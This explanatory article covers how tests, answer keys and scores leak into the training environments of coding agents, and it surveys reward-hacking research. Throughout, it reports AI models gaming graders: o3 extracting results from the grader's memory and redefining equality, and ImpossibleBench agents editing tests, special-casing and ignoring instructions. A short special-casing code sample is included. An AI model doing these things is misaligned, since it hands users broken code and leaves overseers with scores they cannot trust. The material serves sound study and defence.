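# How grading information leaks into the training environments of AI agents

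## What is grading information, and how can it reach an agent that is scored from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader outside the model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The task, files, tools and scoring set-up form the environment, and one run at a task, from the first instruction to the final score, is an episode.

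Grading information is anything not in the task description that helps to predict or raise the score. Developers usually intend to keep it in the grader, and they have reason to worry when it leaks. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The people interviewed about training environments by Epoch AI, a research institute, consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a mark of quality.

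### The loop, the score and the update

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of coding agents, describes the agent's working cycle as a short algorithm. The history starts with only the task. The model reads the history and returns a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command to open a file, the harness (the ordinary, untrained software around the model) runs the command, appends the output to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. The model's context is everything it can read in this way: instructions, opened files, tool output and earlier turns.

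*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) formally describes how such an agent is scored. The true state of the environment, including its full file system and all running processes, is hidden from the agent, which receives only observations, the outputs of its commands. The trained model, called the policy, chooses each action based on the history of actions and observations. Intermediate steps earn no reward. At the end, a test suite runs on the agent's proposed code change, and the reward is 1 if the change passes and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty for very long episodes.

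The training algorithm then uses the reward to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the common family of methods, policy gradients, to one line. With the agent's history in the place of the state, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

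Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ given history $h_t$, and the gradient in front of it is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The advantage, $A$, is a single number computed from the reward. The weights move in the gradient's direction if $A$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

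To compute each episode's advantage, Golubev and colleagues run the policy ten times on the same task, subtract the group's average reward from the episode's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. If three of the ten runs succeed, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.5 and each failure roughly −0.65. If all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

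The reward thus enters only through $A$, as a multiplier on the update. The policy's input is the history $h_t$, which has no term for the reward, so training can work even if the model never reads a score. (Researchers disagree on whether a policy trained this way comes to pursue the reward itself.) But the formula does not restrict what text the history can contain, and the history includes whatever the tools return. If the hidden state includes a file of expected answers and the agent prints that file, the answers enter the history, and the policy can then act on them.

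The update cannot correct for this. Golubev and colleagues apply the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode. If one of the three successful runs succeeded because the agent printed the answer file, the command that printed it gets the same +1.5 advantage as a real repair in another successful run.

### How developers turn a repository into an environment

Software suits this kind of training because a computer can check code by running it. Builders of training environments adopted the format of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from repositories. A repository stores a project's code and the history of its changes, which are called commits. On the hosting site GitHub, users report faults as issues and programmers propose changes as pull requests.

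Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each pull request's new tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept those where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader applies the model's change and runs the fail-to-pass tests, plus a median of 51 others that check whether older functions still work. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same format for training, with a reward of 1 only if every test of both kinds passes.

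*MEnvAgent* (2026) divides the original pull request into a fix patch, which changes the program's logic, and a test patch, which holds the new tests. Both are grading information. The fix patch is the reference solution, or known correct answer, and the test patch contains the scoring rule and many of the expected results. This kind of task depends on hiding the end of a finished piece of work, and developers now automate the process. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a pipeline that turned real issues into more than 10,000 environments across thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. A flaw in such a pipeline can affect thousands of tasks.

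The first systems that Jimenez and colleagues tested had little opportunity to find what was hidden, because they received the issue with a selection of files and wrote their change in one go. Today's agents have a shell, so they can list directories, open files, run programs and sometimes reach the internet. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that code execution in particular opens many unintended routes to a solution. The grader needs the project's code and libraries to run its tests, so builders often run them in the same sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) where the agent has been working. The agent may well be able to reach the grader there, even though the grader is outside the model.

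### What leaks, and by which route

Grading information leaks when it enters the context of an agent that is scored by an external grader. The leaked information may be the score, the scoring rule or the expected answer. A score measures a finished attempt, so it helps only if the agent makes another attempt. The scoring rule shows what the grader checks, and therefore also what it doesn't check. An agent that has the expected answer can submit it without doing the task.

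An invented task makes the routes easier to compare. The agent must write a function that takes a date and answers yes if the town library is open that day and no if it is closed. The task description gives the opening rules in prose, including public holidays and some awkward exceptions. The grader runs the function on 20 dates and compares the answers with a stored key of 13 yeses and 7 noes. The reward is 1 if all 20 match and 0 otherwise. There are 2<sup>20</sup> possible keys, a little over a million, so an agent that guesses at random will almost never earn the reward. A function that always answers yes gets 13 of the 20 right but still earns 0.

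| Channel | What the agent could read in the library task | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A file with the 20 dates and the right answer to each | The whole key |
| Test output | A line reporting that 24 December should give "no", or just the name of the failed test, "closed on Christmas Eve" | Some of the expected answers |
| Grader code | The comparison with a stored list, the location of that list, and the fact that only 20 dates count | The scoring rule |
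| Stored solutions | The library's own working function, still present in a later commit or a cache | The expected answer for any date |
| People's reactions | A user's complaint that the function shows the library open on New Year's Day | One expected answer, and a hint of what this user checks |
| Earlier scores | "13 of 20" for the previous version | The score; an agent that also has the dates can change one answer at a time and work out the key |

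Developers leave some of these channels open on purpose. Programmers at work have tests to run and normally learn from users' complaints that something is broken, so a developer may want an agent to learn from both. The definition still covers these channels, because it depends on whether the text helps to predict the reward. Tests that the agent writes from the task description fall outside the definition, since they contain no information from the grader.

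Accidental leaks are also common. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited the 147 environments in which they trained a team of cooperating agents, reviewing the records every one to three days during training. They found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, such as the correct answer, the marking scheme or the names of hidden tests. Much of this reached the agent without any searching, through feedback text, error messages that builders had exposed so that agents could try again, and tool results that the software had converted to text with their metadata still attached. In SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the name and status of each hidden test. In 14 environments, the agent could recover a solution from its surroundings, such as the repository history, or the grader relied on files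 that the agent could change.

These counts describe one company's collection, though several of the faulty environments came from open datasets that anyone can use for training. The paper concludes that "every model-visible channel is a leak channel". The repaired feedback messages no longer include the answers, but they still report correctness, scores and counts, so the agent still receives some grading information.

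### Answers the model brings with it

A model may also have seen the answer in its pretraining text, before the episode began, because popular open-source projects and their fixes are public. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) sorts the shortcuts that coding agents take into memory, code from the web, local repository history and a category for everything else. It counts a run as a shortcut if the agent writes code from a remembered fix, but not if the agent only wonders what the fix might have been. Gui instead treats recall as honest work, reasoning that the knowledge was already in the model when the run started.

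Gui's reason is the useful one for deciding what counts as a leak. A remembered answer does not come from the environment during the episode, so it is not a leak in the sense used above, even if it is unfair. A builder can delete a file or cut off the network, but as Ludwig and colleagues point out, no change to the environment blocks recall, which leaves only instructions to the agent. Recall is also harder to detect. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues saw bets win 61.8% of the time, where a well-calibrated market would have implied 57.5%. They read this as consistent with hindsight from earlier training. An auditor has little evidence beyond an excess of that size.

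The two sources can also combine. In one run that Gui reproduces, a model working on the video software FFmpeg remembered only that the project had since fixed the fault and where to find the newer code. It tried to download that code, but the network was closed, and it ended up working out the fix from the code it had.

### Reading the grader and altering it

An agent can read grading information without changing the grader, or it can change the grader by deleting a test, rewriting the scoring script, or replacing a function the script relies on. Researchers disagree about whether reading alone counts as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts changes to the tests but not read-only inspection of the test set-up, while Gui counts a deliberate search for the later fix even when the agent finds nothing. Rates of reward hacking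 from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, classifies these cases differently again. "Solution contamination" covers access to information that gives away the answer. "Grader gaming" covers every exploit of a faulty scoring system, including disabling a check and special-casing. Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. In the library task, a function containing the 20 dates and their answers would be special-casing. The agent would have to read the tests to write this function, but it would not have to change the grader.

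Reading grading information often helps an agent tamper with the grader, because seeing how a grader works also shows where it is weak. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a program that did both. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the grader's running process for the correct result, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the grader's timing depended on. In another run, o3 redefined the equality operator so that the grader's comparison always came out true, which works only if the grader uses that operator to compare results.

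METR found that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench task set as on HCAST, where it occurred in 0.7% of runs. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it. The comparison is at best weak evidence for this, because the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran with different supporting software, both of which METR names as possible explanations.

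Even so, a defence against one does not stop the other. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built three machine-learning tasks and ran scripted attacks of both kinds under four sets of restrictions. When they computed the score with a protected copy of the grader, tampering no longer raised the score, but every attempt to read the held-out test data still succeeded. When they blocked access to the data instead, every attempt at tampering succeeded. Only the two measures together stopped both. When language models worked without a script, they tried to change the evaluation code in half of the episodes and never touched the held-out data. The models were small by current standards, so these proportions are weak evidence of what a stronger agent would do. The result about the defences does not depend on the models, because the attacks were scripted.

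### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is behavior in which an agent gets a high reward without completing the intended task. It need not involve a leak. Hamin and Edelman describe cybersecurity tasks in which agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server but instead crashed it with a flood of traffic. These crashes were scored as successes, and at least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark contained one.

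In the Apollo Research and OpenAI paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms some representation of its grader and lets its beliefs about what earns reward guide its actions. They leave open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

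A companion post from the same group, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that hacking and seeking can each occur without the other. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped, and do so without thinking about a grader, which is hacking without seeking. Conversely, an agent on the library task might reason that the grader will probably test public holidays, and so implement the holiday rules with great care. Its function would be correct, and nobody could tell from the code alone that the agent had been thinking about the grader rather than the library's visitors.

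A leak may give the agent an answer to copy, or it may only reveal what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues give an example of the second from an o3 training run without safety training, in which the model added a string-parsing pattern unrelated to its task because a grader file in its sandbox checked for that pattern. They chose the transcript as an illustration, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. To measure the tendency, they had to change what the model believed about its grader and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly, because a model that seeks reward acts the same as one that aims to do the task well as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

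## Why would it matter whether a policy can see its reward?

A leak that gives an agent the answer makes the score for that episode unreliable. The leak would do more lasting harm if it also taught the agent to pursue scores, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches that. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the policy can see its reward.

### Selection instead of incentive

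*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that the reward in reinforcement learning goes only to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and that the model itself receives nothing. If the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act, fall unconscious, and wake again with slightly different inclinations. Ringer therefore objects to the common comparison with a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting and learns to sit in order to get more. A closer comparison is a breeder who tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. The breeder eventually has a dog that sits on command, without ever having given any dog a biscuit.

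Selection can preserve any rule that happened to work in training. Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so training did not favour the rule the researchers meant. Ringer still expects that training on human approval could produce deceptive models. People may reward behaviour that they would reject if they knew more, or training may select a model whose internal goal merely correlates with approval.

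Ringer's post restates part of *Reward is not the optimization target*, an earlier essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. This is narrower than reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, which requires only that beliefs about the grader guide what the model does. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, which are probably about rubbish, bins and arm movements. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its own network. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no earlier press strengthened a thought about the button. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests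 pleasure.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, just as evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but they mostly don't aim at it. Selection for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

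Ringer goes further and concludes that a learned goal will be something other than "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. That premise holds for the basic method, in which the reward only sets the size and direction of an update. Many training systems also have a critic, a second network that learns to predict reward and sometimes shares weights with the policy. Ringer replied to commenters that a critic doesn't change the policy's own inputs. An exception raised in the same discussion is the decision transformer, which takes a requested reward as an input and generates actions to match it. Because Ringer's premise is about the network's inputs, a tool result that reports a score makes it false for that episode.

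### A bandit whose arms swap

Turner later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without modelling what its actions will cause. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whose argument appears in the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, replies that even these methods can produce a policy that optimises reward. The trained policy may contain its own learning procedure, which may work quite differently from the one that trained it.

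Gwern's example is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, called arms, that each pay 1 or nothing. Suppose that during training the left arm pays with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1. The first policy is a network with no inputs, so it can learn only a fixed probability of pulling left. It learns to pull left almost always. If the two probabilities then swap, it keeps pulling left and collects about 10 payouts in the next 100 pulls.

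Further training corrects this only slowly. Let $\theta$ be the single number that sets the probability $\pi$ of pulling left, with $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the arms pay with probabilities $p_L$ and $p_R$, the expected reward per pull, $J$, changes with $\theta$ as follows:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \pi(1-\pi)(p_L - p_R)$$

After the swap, $p_L - p_R$ is −0.8, so the gradient favors the right arm. But at $\pi = 0.99$ its size is only about 0.008, compared with 0.2 at $\pi = 0.5$. The policy rarely tries the right arm, so it produces little evidence that the right arm is better. Gwern agrees with Turner that this network learned an action that training happened to select and does not pursue reward.

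The second policy is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, and its input includes the history of its rewards. The developer trains it with the same algorithm, on episodes in which the payoffs sometimes swap, and then freezes the weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a swap has just occurred. The left arm fails with probability 0.1 if there was no swap and 0.9 if there was, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 9.

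| Failures in a row on the left arm | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap | Expected payoff of staying | Expected payoff of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The best policy keeps pulling left after two failures and switches after the third. A payout on the left arm divides the odds that the arms have swapped by 9, so one success cancels one failure. If the swap is real and permanent, a policy that follows this rule collects about 87 payouts in the next 100 pulls. In Gwern's illustration, the network switches after about five failures, because the number depends on the arms and the prior. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The policy adapts because training produced a network that uses past payoffs as evidence.

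Gwern adds that if the network also had an input naming the rewarded arm, it would learn to use that input and would switch arms without a single failure. Similarly, a policy that can read a leaked answer doesn't have to spend attempts finding out what is rewarded, as it would if it saw only past scores.

Reward information in the input thus makes reward-tracking both learnable and useful. The network without this input could not have learned the switching rule however long it trained, because it never saw the rewards the rule depends on. The example does not produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because earning reward is the whole task in a bandit and the agent never has to choose between them. For a coding agent, earning reward and doing the task can differ. In the library task, an agent that uses its reported scores to correct stored answers one by one never has to get the opening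 rules right.

### Taking the reward out of the input

Experiments with small networks support Gwern's mechanism. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandit episodes of 100 pulls each, drawing new payoff probabilities for every episode. At each step the network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull. They froze the weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, though it did not match the optimal method for this problem.

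They also removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else. Performance fell to chance, even on the easiest version, in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The training algorithm still used every reward to update the weights, but the good arm changed from one episode to the next, so the policy could only identify it from rewards in its input. *MAMBA* (2024) reports a similar result for an agent that has to find its goal in a set of rooms. The average return was 156.2 with the reward in the observation and 11.5 without it.

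In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the payoff probabilities drift slowly in some episodes and fast in others. The frozen network adjusted more quickly to new results when payoffs were changing fast, although the pattern of its own rewards was the only evidence of which kind of episode it was in. This setup is close to Gwern's swapping bandit. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) found that the internal activity of such networks works as a belief state, a running estimate of which task they face. This supports the idea that they track probabilities. The estimate may be less exact than the table above. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that the learned policy approximates the ideal one only if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best solution.

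A policy of this kind can also learn to search for information about its reward. In a third experiment by Wang and colleagues, nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The eleventh arm's reward indicated which arm gave 5. With five pulls, an agent that starts with the eleventh arm earns 20.55 on average, while one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the best one earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, giving up immediate reward to learn where the larger reward was. A coding agent that spends its first few commands searching for test files faces a similar trade-off. If the search takes few commands and sometimes finds the tests, training will favour it.

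Reward information is unusually valuable in these experiments because the agent has no other way to learn what it is supposed to do. A coding agent has a task description and could often do the work without feedback from the grader. It also usually receives only one reward, at the end, and *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* cites earlier work in which a network of this type did poorly when rewards were sparse. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that language models can improve over repeated attempts when their context includes earlier scores, though *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes the process as closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

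An agent may also see its reward and ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. Its input included its past rewards, which were positive for a correct sphere and negative for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and kept receiving negative rewards, although it would have done better by standing still. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, notes that it would even repeat a wrong path after its guide had gone.

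The expert was right throughout training, so an agent that watched its rewards closely would have gained little over one that followed the expert. In the bandit experiments, an agent that ignored its rewards performed at chance. The comparison suggests that agents learn to track a visible reward when it often changes what they should do next. A policy cannot use a score that arrives only after its last action. But when an environment returns the status of each hidden test after every failed submission, as Zarov and colleagues found in SWE-rebench V2, the agent has a reason to read that status and act on it.

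### Inferring the reward without being shown it

Keeping scores and graders out of the context may not prevent a policy from tracking reward. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues in a comment under Turner's essay that a system that understands the world well can choose the actions it expects to be rewarded. He thinks this strategy will tend to outperform simply trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select it over time. The policy would not need to read a score if it could guess well what the grader will accept.

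The library task shows how this could happen without a leak. Suppose the stored key wrongly marks the library as open on Easter Monday because the function that generated the key ignored that holiday. The description correctly lists the library as closed. In nine of ten runs, the policy follows the description and fails. In the tenth, it guesses that the key came from existing code and that such code often misses movable holidays. It returns "open" and passes. Under the scoring method of Golubev and colleagues, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful run gets an advantage of +3 and each of the others gets about −0.33. The update makes the policy more likely to guess at the grader's errors, even though the key was not visible in any run.

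One such update would have little effect. But if many environments have mistakes of the same kind, the policy can learn the pattern. Christiano argues that reward and task completion diverge in ordinary training unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward. This weakens Turner's example of the red object, in which reward always coincides with the goal. Coding graders rarely match reward to the goal that closely, because a test suite checks a limited number of inputs and an incorrect program can pass.

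Turner answers with the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze. An update that makes "go right" more likely when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, has to strengthen computations that use features distinguishing exits from walls. It does not have to strengthen any that represent where the computer stores the reward. Turner therefore expects training to build knowledge of mazes, and sees no comparable pressure to build a concern for the stored number. Turner also objects that Christiano's argument explains why a reward-pursuing policy would score well, but not how training would produce one. Reinforcement learning updates a policy only on what it has done, so a policy that never tries to influence its reward will never have that behaviour strengthened.

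Turner adds that a capable agent might deliberately avoid such experiences. For example, an agent that has learned in training to value raspberries might face a maze containing a blueberry with a much larger reward. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it values, it may stay away, just as a person may refuse an addictive drug. Christiano doubted that limited exploration could protect an interest in the task. In a later comment, he argued that this would work only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly in practice.

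The exchange took place in 2022, and Turner has since withdrawn part of the essay's argument. The essay assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so other aims would take hold first. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner acknowledges that language models are already familiar with the concept of reward when they begin reinforcement learning. A model may therefore have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Partly for this reason, and partly because models may have learned from their pretraining text that clever AIs pursue reward, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than the essay did.

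Turner still holds that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and points out that in most reported reward hacking, the system finds an unintended solution, such as storing the expected answers to tests. In an Anthropic experiment that gave Claude increasingly direct opportunities to cheat, Claude modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner says the prediction would be proved wrong by a system that, after standard training, tries to influence the reward signal itself and, when it can either get the reward without doing the task or do the task without getting the reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

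A system could fall well short of that standard and still fit Christiano's description. The agent that guesses the Easter Monday mistake never touches its reward signal, but it expects the grader to accept a function it has reason to think is wrong, so it writes that function. Højmark and colleagues found evidence for this weaker tendency in the o3 training run, where the model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The weaker tendency matters more for developers deciding what to hide, because it is enough to make a model write code for the grader instead of the user.

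Hiding the grader still limits what a policy can infer. The policy can learn regularities that recur across many environments, such as the kinds of cases that tests usually skip, because training updates gradually build these into its weights. But it can't know an arbitrary detail of one grader, such as a typing error in the answer for 3 November, before it has to answer. An agent that can read the answer key can use both kinds of information. Keeping the key out of the context therefore makes reward-tracking slower to learn and less precise, but a sufficiently knowledgeable policy may still learn it.

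### The proposal to blind the agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists several possible defences against reward hacking. One of them, adversarial blinding, is meant to prevent an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, which would make the reward harder to hack. This would address what the agent infers as well as what leaks to it. The proposal borrows a technique for making a network ignore a chosen variable. Typically, a second network tries to predict the variable from the first network's internal activity, and training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. The paper compares adversarial blinding to cross-validation, in which a statistical model is tested on data it did not see during fitting.

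The paper gave the idea one paragraph and no experiment, and little seems to have come of it under that name. One difficulty is deciding what to blind the agent to. Amodei and colleagues suggest preventing or penalising mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the grader is any good, however, understanding the task already helps to predict the reward. In the library task, an agent that knows the opening rules knows most of the key, and an agent with no information about the key could not do the work. The penalty would have to apply only to what the agent knows about the grader beyond the task description:

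$$I(Z; G \mid D)$$

Here $Z$ is the agent's internal state, $G$ is the grader's rule, $D$ is the description, and $I$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $G$ given $D$. To compute the penalty, a developer would need to separate the grader's peculiarities from the task. This is especially hard when the agent is a language model that has read a lot about software testing, because the knowledge that helps it guess what a test suite checks also helps it write good code.

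The same list includes a simpler suggestion, to isolate the agent from its reward signal with a sandbox and other methods from computer security. Developers do this when they keep held-out tests and protected graders beyond the agent's reach. Isolation controls what enters the context and doesn't change the agent's general knowledge, so it can stop an agent from reading the key but not from guessing the Easter Monday mistake.

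Elsewhere in the paper, Amodei and colleagues describe a setting in which the agent sees only some of its rewards. Careful human evaluation is expensive, so the agent would learn from a few reliable scores and, the rest of the time, from signs of success that are easier to measure. In one version, it could ask to see its reward when that would be most useful. They suggest that this setting might encourage openness, because an agent that uses those signs to predict an evaluation has a reason to keep them accurate. A cleaning robot that hid a mess under a rug would make a clean-looking floor a less reliable sign of a good score. But if the evaluator never looks under the rug, a robot that can see its scores may learn that hiding the mess earns a good one.

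## What do agents do when they can read the tests they are scored on?

Programmers write tests to check code and to record what the code should do. A new colleague on the library project who finds a test expecting "no" for 24 December learns that the library closes on Christmas Eve, perhaps faster than from the opening rules. An agent can legitimately use the test in the same way, to settle a question that the written specification leaves open. But the test also contains the answer for that date, and the agent can copy it without working out the rule.

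### Special-casing

In the library task, special-casing the visible tests could look like this:

```python
ANSWERS = {"2026-01-01": "no", "2026-06-09": "yes", ...}  # the 20 test dates

def is_open(date):
    return ANSWERS.get(date, "yes")
```

If the grader uses only those 20 dates, the function earns the full reward. For every other date, it says the library is open. A developer could catch this with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. If the library is open on 65% of dates, as in the visible tests, the chance that the function gets ten new dates all right is 0.65<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.3%.

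A mixture of real work and copied answers is harder to catch. Suppose the function calculates the weekly opening hours correctly but lists only the holidays that appear in the tests, so that it is wrong on one date in ten. It will pass a set of ten held-out tests about 35% of the time.

A reviewer can also look for special-casing in the code itself. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists two signs: constants that match expected values in the tests, and chains of conditions that check for the exact inputs the tests use. The auditor then changes one of these inputs slightly and runs the program again. For example, asking about 24 December of the following year would show whether the program has a rule for Christmas Eve or only a memorised date.

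In real code, a passing run seldom shows whether the agent solved the problem or fitted its code to the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a run on Carbon, a PHP date library, in which the agent added a condition that checked whether the user had replaced some default settings, because a visible test used that configuration. The paper classes this as overfitting to visible tests but describes the harm only as a risk, since the change might also work well on untested cases.

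### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this doubt by making honest success impossible. It used 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests so that they contradicted the task description. A one-off alteration replaces a single expected value. In one contest problem, for example, the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A conflicting alteration keeps the original check and adds another that expects a different result for the same input.

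The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. Zhong and colleagues told them to follow the description, not to edit the tests, and to stop if they found a faulty test. A correct program always fails an altered test, so an agent can pass only by breaking these instructions. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, and the ideal score is 0%.

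The argument holds only if every alteration contradicts the task. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the project developers' fix and on the unchanged code. They discarded an alteration if either version passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

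GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Difficulty does not seem to have driven the cheating, because the models cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones.

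The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests. Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.
- They redefined comparison. GPT-5 gave Django, a web framework, an error code that counted as equal to any string.
- They recorded extra information between calls, so that the same input could produce different results. Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database client and returned a different database name on the second call.
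- They special-cased. GPT-4.1 checked for an attribute name that appeared in a test and returned the string that the test expected.

The one-off tasks change only one value, so a single special case is enough to pass, and OpenAI's models mostly cheated that way. In a conflicting task, the program has to give two different answers to the same input, which an ordinary lookup table cannot do. On these tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Models did not always cheat less on these harder tasks. For example, o3 cheated on 49% of them, a higher rate than on the one-off tasks.

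### What changed the cheating rate

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions, the access to tests, the number of submissions and the ways to end a run.

| Change | Altered tasks | Cheating | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording instead of loosest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%; o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant difference |
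| Strict wording instead of looser | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench, both kinds | Near zero | Lower |
| Read-only tests | SWE-bench, both kinds | Test editing stopped; other methods continued | Restored |
| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average from 33% to 38% | Average from 80% to 83% |
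| Option to stop and flag the problem | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%; o3 from 49% to 12%; much smaller effect on Opus 4.1 | Slightly lower |

Every version of the instructions prohibited editing the tests. The loosest also asked the model to pass all of them, which it could not do without cheating. Removing that request made little difference. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the problems. The strictest version asked the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if it found a faulty one, and not to shape its code around the tests. All the headline rates come from strict wording of this kind, so the models cheated on SWE-bench even though they had been explicitly told to stop if they found a faulty test.

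The effect may be weaker on SWE-bench because a contradiction is harder to recognise in a large repository. One Django task was to replace an outdated option name with a newer one, but the altered test gave priority to the outdated name. Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

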